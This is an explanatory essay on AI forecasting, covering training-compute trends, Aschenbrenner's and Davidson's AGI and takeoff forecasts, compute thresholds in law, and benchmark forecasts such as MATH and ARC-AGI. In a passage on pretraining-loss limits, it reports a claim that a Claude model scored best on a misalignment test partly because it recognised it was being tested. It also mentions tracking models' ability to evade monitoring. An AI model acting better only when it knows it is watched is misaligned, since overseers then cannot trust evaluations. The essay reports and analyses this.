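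### OpenAI's 2018 measurement

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. The series begins with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

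OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* chart plots training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or roughly 10^20 operations. When a paper described its network in full, OpenAI counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images 90 times each, which comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. When a paper gave only the hardware, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time. This method gives 0.0058 for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the 300,000-fold rise on the chart.

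The choice of results matters more. OpenAI included only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the chart shows the size of the largest training runs, not how much compute progress required. A separate list of important results that needed little compute includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Training the model in that paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

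Part of the growth came from faster chips, but most came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips, while the large training runs of 2014 to 2016 used between 10 and 100.

OpenAI cautiously concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but added that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen meanwhile. It urged early work on safety and misuse, but gave no compute threshold or date for any ability. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware.

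### Too expensive to last

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when this growth would become unaffordable. Compute in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

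Going from $10 million to $20 billion is an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude, which the trend would cover in about four years. It would reach the government's limit after five or six years. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey concluded that it would end within 3.5 to 10 years unless AI itself made the economy grow at an extraordinary rate.

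He also noted that if the trend continued, in 3.5 years the largest experiment would pass one estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. But he also suggested asking whether artificial general intelligence was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought the gap was larger should expect artificial general intelligence to take more than six years.

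The Effective Altruism Forum post *On AI and Compute* contrasts Carey's view with a gloomier one from Ben Garfinkel. People had already seen how much AI improved between 2012 and 2018, he argued, so learning that this improvement took 300,000 times as much compute should lower their estimate of how much each further increase in compute would improve AI.

Almost four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology repeated the cost calculation in *AI and Compute*. They priced the trend line at Google's advertised rate for renting its own AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, a model on the trend line would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper compute would delay the GDP crossing by only five months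 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and by eleven months if it doubled every two years.

They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest. Besides cost, they cited the limited supply of AI chips and congestion between the thousands of processors that train very large models. They argued that future progress would have to rely more on algorithms, better chips and specialised applications.

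### The slower trend that replaced it

The 3.4-month doubling trend did break, probably before Lohn and Musser wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with 20,000 on their own trend line. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1,860, so compute had only doubled in the two and a half years between the two systems, while OpenAI's rate would have multiplied it by about 500.

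A better explanation than cost is that DeepMind's Go programs, which were far larger than other systems of their day, came at the end of OpenAI's series and made the line steeper than the general trend. Cost can't have been the reason, because Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a realistic estimate for GPT-3, and any large technology company could easily afford that.

Growth continued at a lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every 5.2 months multiplies it by about 3,000.

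If OpenAI's trend had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs would have used about 3 × 10^31 operations by July 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for the Grok 4 model that xAI released that month, used about 5 × 10^26, some 50,000 times fewer.

Even the slower trend depends on resources that cannot grow as fast forever. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year and the compute that a dollar buys is rising 1.5-fold, which together account for the fivefold growth in training compute. Training runs have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to this. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which making them longer would no longer make economic sense. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training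 compute.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves some room for this. Carey's argument therefore still holds for the slower trend, but with later dates.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that turned the compute trend into a forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2027. He counted orders of magnitude (OOMs) and claimed that this method "requires no esoteric beliefs, merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". Oscar, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage in a summary.

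*From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts its count of effective compute with the four years from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. Training compute rose by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a model of a given quality by a factor of 10 to 100, equivalent to another one to two orders of magnitude. Together, these give 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

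Aschenbrenner then added gains he called "unhobbling". A trained model may have abilities that it can't yet use, just as a person would do badly at mathematics if they had to answer every problem with the first thing that came to mind. Training the model on people's ratings of its answers, prompting it to reason step by step, and giving it tools and a longer memory make it more useful without a larger training run. Aschenbrenner thought these gains were about as important as the other two, and expected the next ones to turn chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

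*Situational Awareness* illustrates the effect of this growth by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler who could string together a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler.

Aschenbrenner then extended the trends. An abstract of his argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts the rates at about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. In Oscar's summary, four more years would add three to six orders of magnitude. If that produced another jump as big as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, the model would be as able as an expert. With more unhobbling, it would be a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee, uses a computer as a person does, and works on a project for weeks without supervision.

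People can do AI research remotely, so Aschenbrenner expected such systems to automate it. He thought AI companies would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. He expected these to compress ten years of algorithmic progress, five or more orders of magnitude, into a year or less and produce superintelligence. He accepted that the copies would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, but argued that they could work about ten times as fast as human researchers by making better use of it.

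The six parts of this argument depend on very different kinds of support.

| Part of the argument | Aschenbrenner's claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Half an order of magnitude a year | Measurement (Epoch AI finds 0.7 since 2020) |
| Algorithms | Half an order of magnitude a year | Measurement, but the rate varies with the test |
| Unhobbling | From chatbot to agent | Judgment, from examples with no common unit |
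| What past growth bought | Preschooler to smart high-schooler | Analogy |
| What the next jump buys | Drop-in remote worker by 2027 | Extension of the analogy |
| Automated research | Ten years of progress in one | Argument from assumed inputs |

Even the measured parts are harder to separate than the table suggests. The second version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that engineers work constantly to keep ever larger groups of chips busy. If they succeed, a company's chips run at the same percentage of peak speed as before while its models get bigger. An outside observer would record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although much of the growth depended on software improvements.

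The argument depends most on its comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the first of the argument's leaps of faith. GPT-4 knew far more than any teenager but failed at things that most teenagers find easy, so whether the comparison holds depends on which tasks one compares. School ages also have no unit of measurement, and the data don't show that going from a high-schooler to an expert colleague takes the same number of orders of magnitude as going from a preschooler to a high-schooler. If it takes three more orders of magnitude, the predicted date moves back by about three years.

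The compute and algorithm trends alone do not quite deliver the projected jump by 2027, either. Each adds half an order of magnitude a year, so together they add one. At that rate, repeating the jump of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, takes until between late 2027 and early 2029. To finish by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner needs the low end of the estimate for that jump, faster growth, or a contribution from unhobbling, which he had not measured in the same units.

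### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. He expected the largest cluster of AI chips in 2026 to have the computing power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard, and to draw about a gigawatt of electricity. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. His overall growth rate for effective compute, tenfold a year, is also close to the 10.7-fold annual growth measured from 2020 to 2025.

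*Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. By late 2026, the strongest models did much better than most graduates on written problems, especially in mathematics. But the prediction was hard to prove wrong because it didn't specify whether AI would outpace graduates on written problems or in their jobs, which involve much more.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in remote worker still has a year to come true. His expectation that AI would start to speed up its own development already looks better than it did in 2024. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the AI Futures Project's November estimate of that speedup was a factor of at least 1.7, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. An intelligence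 explosion on Aschenbrenner's scale requires a factor of ten, which did not come from the trend lines. The 1.7 estimate is evidence that the feedback has begun, but it doesn't show that the speedup will reach ten.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

A year before Aschenbrenner, Tom Davidson tried to replace the analogy with a quantity. His 2023 report on takeoff speeds maps effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, then simulates how that share feeds back into the growth of effective compute.

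Davidson's mapping from effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks AI can do needs two numbers. The first is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. His central guess was about 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s. The second is how much less compute would train an AI that could readily do 20% of the tasks. He put this at four orders of magnitude less, or about 10^32 FLOP, and the share would rise from 20% to 100% as training runs grew between those two sizes. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who used to do it.

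At each small time step in the simulation, people and AI systems do research on chips and algorithms. AI takes over more of that research as the share of automated tasks rises, but the tasks that only people can do limit total research output. Discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Companies and governments invest more once they see what AI can do. All of this determines how much bigger the next training run can be, and so how many more tasks AI can take over at the next step.

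Davidson's median result was about three years from 20% to 100%. He and Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, and at that rate four orders of magnitude take a little over seven years. His simulated run covers them in less than half the time because feedback from automation and investment raises growth to an average of more than 20-fold a year.

At the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would close in less than four years, even with no further acceleration from AI. If that is the gap, takeoff from Davidson's starting point would be fast without any intelligence explosion. A gap of eight orders of magnitude would take nearly eight years to close.

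The size of the gap therefore matters most, and Davidson had only indirect evidence for it, such as how ability varies with brain size among people and animals, and how unevenly AI systems improve across tasks. Nobody had measured the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI could do at several levels of effective compute, which is what the mapping describes. His model still improves on school ages, because researchers can try to measure a share of tasks with surveys and experiments, and because a reader can change the gap and see how the takeoff changes.

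### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

All of these forecasts treat the size of a training run as the main quantity that grows. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published evidence from inside Anthropic that training run size no longer separates the best models from the rest. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer.

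Aschenbrenner's growth rate for training compute, half an order of magnitude a year from about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, implies around 10^27 operations for a large model in mid-2026. Grok 4 was on this trend in 2025. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most a tenth of the compute that the trend implies for 2026, and at most a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It is an upper limit for most models, not an estimate for each, so outsiders cannot use it to draw a new trend line. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Anthropic had earlier told a writer, whom Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of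 dollars and was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger. Most models from the next year were still below 10^26.

Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the main figures from its charts. Claude pretraining loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

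Reinforcement learning added gains that loss does not measure. The three Sonnet models had the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5.

Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, so the total that a company owns matters even when no single run is very large. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

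This weakens raw training compute as a metric more than it weakens effective compute, which includes the algorithmic gains. But researchers can't count those gains as directly as they count operations. They estimate them by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed score, so the estimate depends on the score they choose. As algorithms account for more of the growth, a trend in effective compute becomes a trend in benchmark scores expressed in different units, so it predicts those scores partly by construction.

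### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers had adopted training compute for practical reasons. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can detect large amounts of compute, count it and deny people access to it, and that only a few companies make the chips. Before a training run starts, a developer also knows roughly how many operations it will take, but can test the model's abilities only after the run.

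In October 2023 a US executive order, which a later president revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number to define the frontier models whose developers must follow their safety rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

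A fixed number of operations becomes a weaker test every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take only about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) warned of this effect, projecting that effective compute could reach about a million times what trained GPT-4 and that better algorithms and hardware would quickly cut the cost of matching older models.

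Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall outside state laws written for frontier models, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded the same day as Kaplan's post. He said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had been urging lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed its training was more efficient, which makes the proposal more credible than one that would burden only competitors. But at a threefold gain a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress.

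The problem is worse for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* argued that the figure weakened the case for plans to slow AI by monitoring large groups of chips. Plan A, one such plan, assumed that governments could safely publish algorithmic advances because they would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than its designers thought, smaller and less visible clusters will be enough. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. He estimated that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the latest algorithms.

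In November 2026 Pachocki had proposed a different yardstick: AI companies would agree not to train models below certain levels of pretraining loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached set milestones. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data that a count of operations leaves out. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on its own code had been falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR. The Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up nearly as much over the same months, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability either.

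Kaplan objected that a limit on loss would have stopped the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI score (137 against 149). He also thought that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, and that a limit would push them towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models. As evidence that this could be less safe, he compared four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score (3.19), and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best (2.67). 机器之心 notes his caveat that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

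The AI Futures Project supported a limit on loss but also wanted to restrict algorithmic research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) pointed out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. Those unused discoveries could leak, or could let a company that broke the agreement catch up very quickly. The three also thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

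Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

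## Benchmark scores: forecasts of exam results and readings of the ARC puzzles

The simplest way to track what finished models can do, as Kaplan proposes, is to give them an exam and record the percentage of correct answers. Forecasters have bet on such percentages since 2021, so there is a record of how well they did. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, became a popular sign of how close AI was to general intelligence.

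### How a percentage grows

A percentage cannot keep doubling, so the exponential formula that works for compute does not fit it. A common substitute is to assume that the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially. If a model gets a share *s* of the questions right, its odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), and

*odds(t) = odds₀ × 2^(t/d)*

Converting the odds back into percentages gives an S-curve. A score of 2% rises to 14% after three doublings of the odds, to 72% after four more and to 95% after another three. Progress in percentage points looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although the odds grew at the same rate throughout. The flattening near 100% comes from the scale and is not evidence that AI is slowing down.

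In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd attributed his underestimate to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last and not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

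A test saturates when models score near its maximum. On a 100-question test, models scoring 98% and 99% differ by one answer. Test makers then write a harder test or, like Epoch AI, combine many tests into one scale.

Charts of scores often include a line for human performance, but its height depends on who took the test and under what rules. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created it, put expert performance at roughly 90% and thought most people would score below 50%. The people whose scores his group collected worked without calculators. When GPT-4 reached 84.3% in August 2023 with a tool for running code, forecasters disagreed about whether the score should count.

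### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four tests. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI would reach on each test by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the odds of a correct answer would roughly double each year. Steinhardt found this surprisingly fast. But the score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly four years of expected progress had happened in one. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

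The forecasts were more accurate on the other two tests. The score on a video-recognition test was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, the score was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%.

The jump on MATH came from a single model, Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text, reasoned step by step, and gave the most common of its many attempted answers. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, they wrote that scores were rising so slowly with model size that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were right, but the few scores available in 2021 were not enough to predict when that progress would come.

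Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. The average payout was only about $20 a question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and no such limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. He concluded that progress had been truly surprising, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

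In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June, this time listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompting. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. He estimated that about 8 of the 18 points gained on MATH came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected gains of that size from better step-by-step reasoning, but not from this training method. Two good forecasts are not much evidence, as he said, but listing causes worked better than extrapolating a smooth curve from scores on a test that hardly anyone had tried to beat.

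### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters expected computing prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
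|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' error came from not following the news. In the first round, held around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, when Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

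Participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions that the Institute could score, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters beat neither a formula that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the no-change formula but not trend extrapolation. The Institute attributes some of this to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. These results support extrapolation in general more than they support extrapolating AI test scores, which can jump as MATH scores did.

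### ARC-AGI and o3

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn new skills efficiently, including skills that nobody had prepared the system for. An exam on familiar material can't measure this, because a model may have practised on thousands of similar questions.

Each ARC puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that every puzzle has its own rule and requires no language or factual knowledge, only basic concepts such as objects and counting, which children usually have before the age of four.

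Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two of them solved. The organisers could therefore say that people can solve every puzzle, but an average person might not score 100%.

GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On December 5, 2024, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that the test "remains unbeaten" after five years and called it the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. Fifteen days later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5%, above the organisers' 85% target for their main prize.

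In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's score a breakthrough and told readers to revise their intuitions about AI. He argued that giving GPT-4 more compute would never have produced this score. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

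ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, had paid people about $5 a puzzle. At the prices the foundation later used, o3 cost $26 a puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher one, where it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. A high score also did not necessarily show general ability. Chollet noted that a large ensemble of contest entries, which used little compute, could score 81% on the private puzzles. People had built those entries specifically for ARC, and nobody suggested that they were generally intelligent.

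The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation had launched that March, it scored under 3%. Chollet had predicted the previous December that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet's reading of the December result still holds up well. Systems that reason at length before answering went on to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and to solve every problem in a leading university programming contest. People were right to take the December score as a sign that AI could now handle many problems it had not seen before, but those who took it as a sign of general intelligence would have had trouble explaining the 3% score.

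### The successor tests

AI systems came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. A company named Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 a puzzle, with a program that made the model repeatedly check and improve its answers. In January 2026, Chollet and his co-organisers judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score, and wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%. The judgment about innovation held up less well, at least in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October.

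For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, and is meant to measure how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as making the same demands on AI agents as real-world tasks do.

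Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in early 2026. That summer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2%, from the 7.8% set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5 with stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. Opus 5 also translated some of the games into algebra, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

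In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC Prize's interactive puzzles, depending on how the testers connected the model to them. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), the lower score comes from the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The higher one comes from an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The standard software allows a fairer comparison between companies, but the adapter better shows what customers can get from the model. OpenAI used the 99.9% score in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and wrote that the model "saturates" the test. A trend line through these scores would have to mix the two kinds of measurement or leave one out.

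*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline. Two months later, several models were close to the maximum score, as these scores from ARC Prize's *Results* show.

| Model (date in 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 (November 17) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon (November 10) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
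| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small (November 5) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 17) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The top three models have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, so that test can no longer rank them. Inkling 2 Small is at least 95 points behind them on ARC-AGI-3, though its two-point gap on ARC-AGI-1 might suggest that it is nearly as capable. DeepSeek's model scores lower than Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but higher on ARC-AGI-3.

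The first ARC test lasted five years, the second about a year and a half, and the third less than a year. If test designers are running out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, Chollet's criterion for AGI may be close to being met. But a test's lifetime also depends on how much effort AI companies put into it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores with their models in 2025, which gave them a reason to care about the results. The criterion also requires that designers try to find such tasks and fail, which no score on an existing test can show.

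### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. A company can also deliberately train a model on questions similar to those in a test. Either way, the score rises more than the ability the test is meant to measure.

OpenAI had trained the December version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the organisers published those puzzles for practice, and an OpenAI researcher said they made up a tiny fraction of the training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was among those who objected, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Chollet had designed ARC so that nobody could prepare for it, so practice is harder to excuse than on an ordinary exam.

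ARC Prize did not get to test a version of the December model without this practice. The closest comparison is with the model OpenAI released in April, which had no direct training on ARC. That model scored 53% at the medium setting, 23 points below the December model's lower score. Practice may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI had also changed the model, tuned it for chat and given it less compute. The April model's training data may also have included some ARC puzzles from the internet.

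The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in the 2025 contest, shows more clearly what specialised training can do. It has 7 million parameters and no general pretraining, and it can't write text or code. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the 41% that the released o3 got on its low setting, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8%, more than double o3's score.

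Keeping the test puzzles secret helps less than it used to. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They argued that seeing many public puzzles prepares a model for the private ones if the two sets are similar enough. They could not say how many points this added to the score, or whether Google had included the material on purpose.

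Some test makers keep answers out of models' training data by asking about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, which Epoch AI includes among its benchmarks, has models assign probabilities to such events. This method has no obvious equivalent for most other skills.

### From scores to jobs

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it arrived by then. The corresponding date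 for superforecasters was 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century moves the experts' median to the late 2050s.

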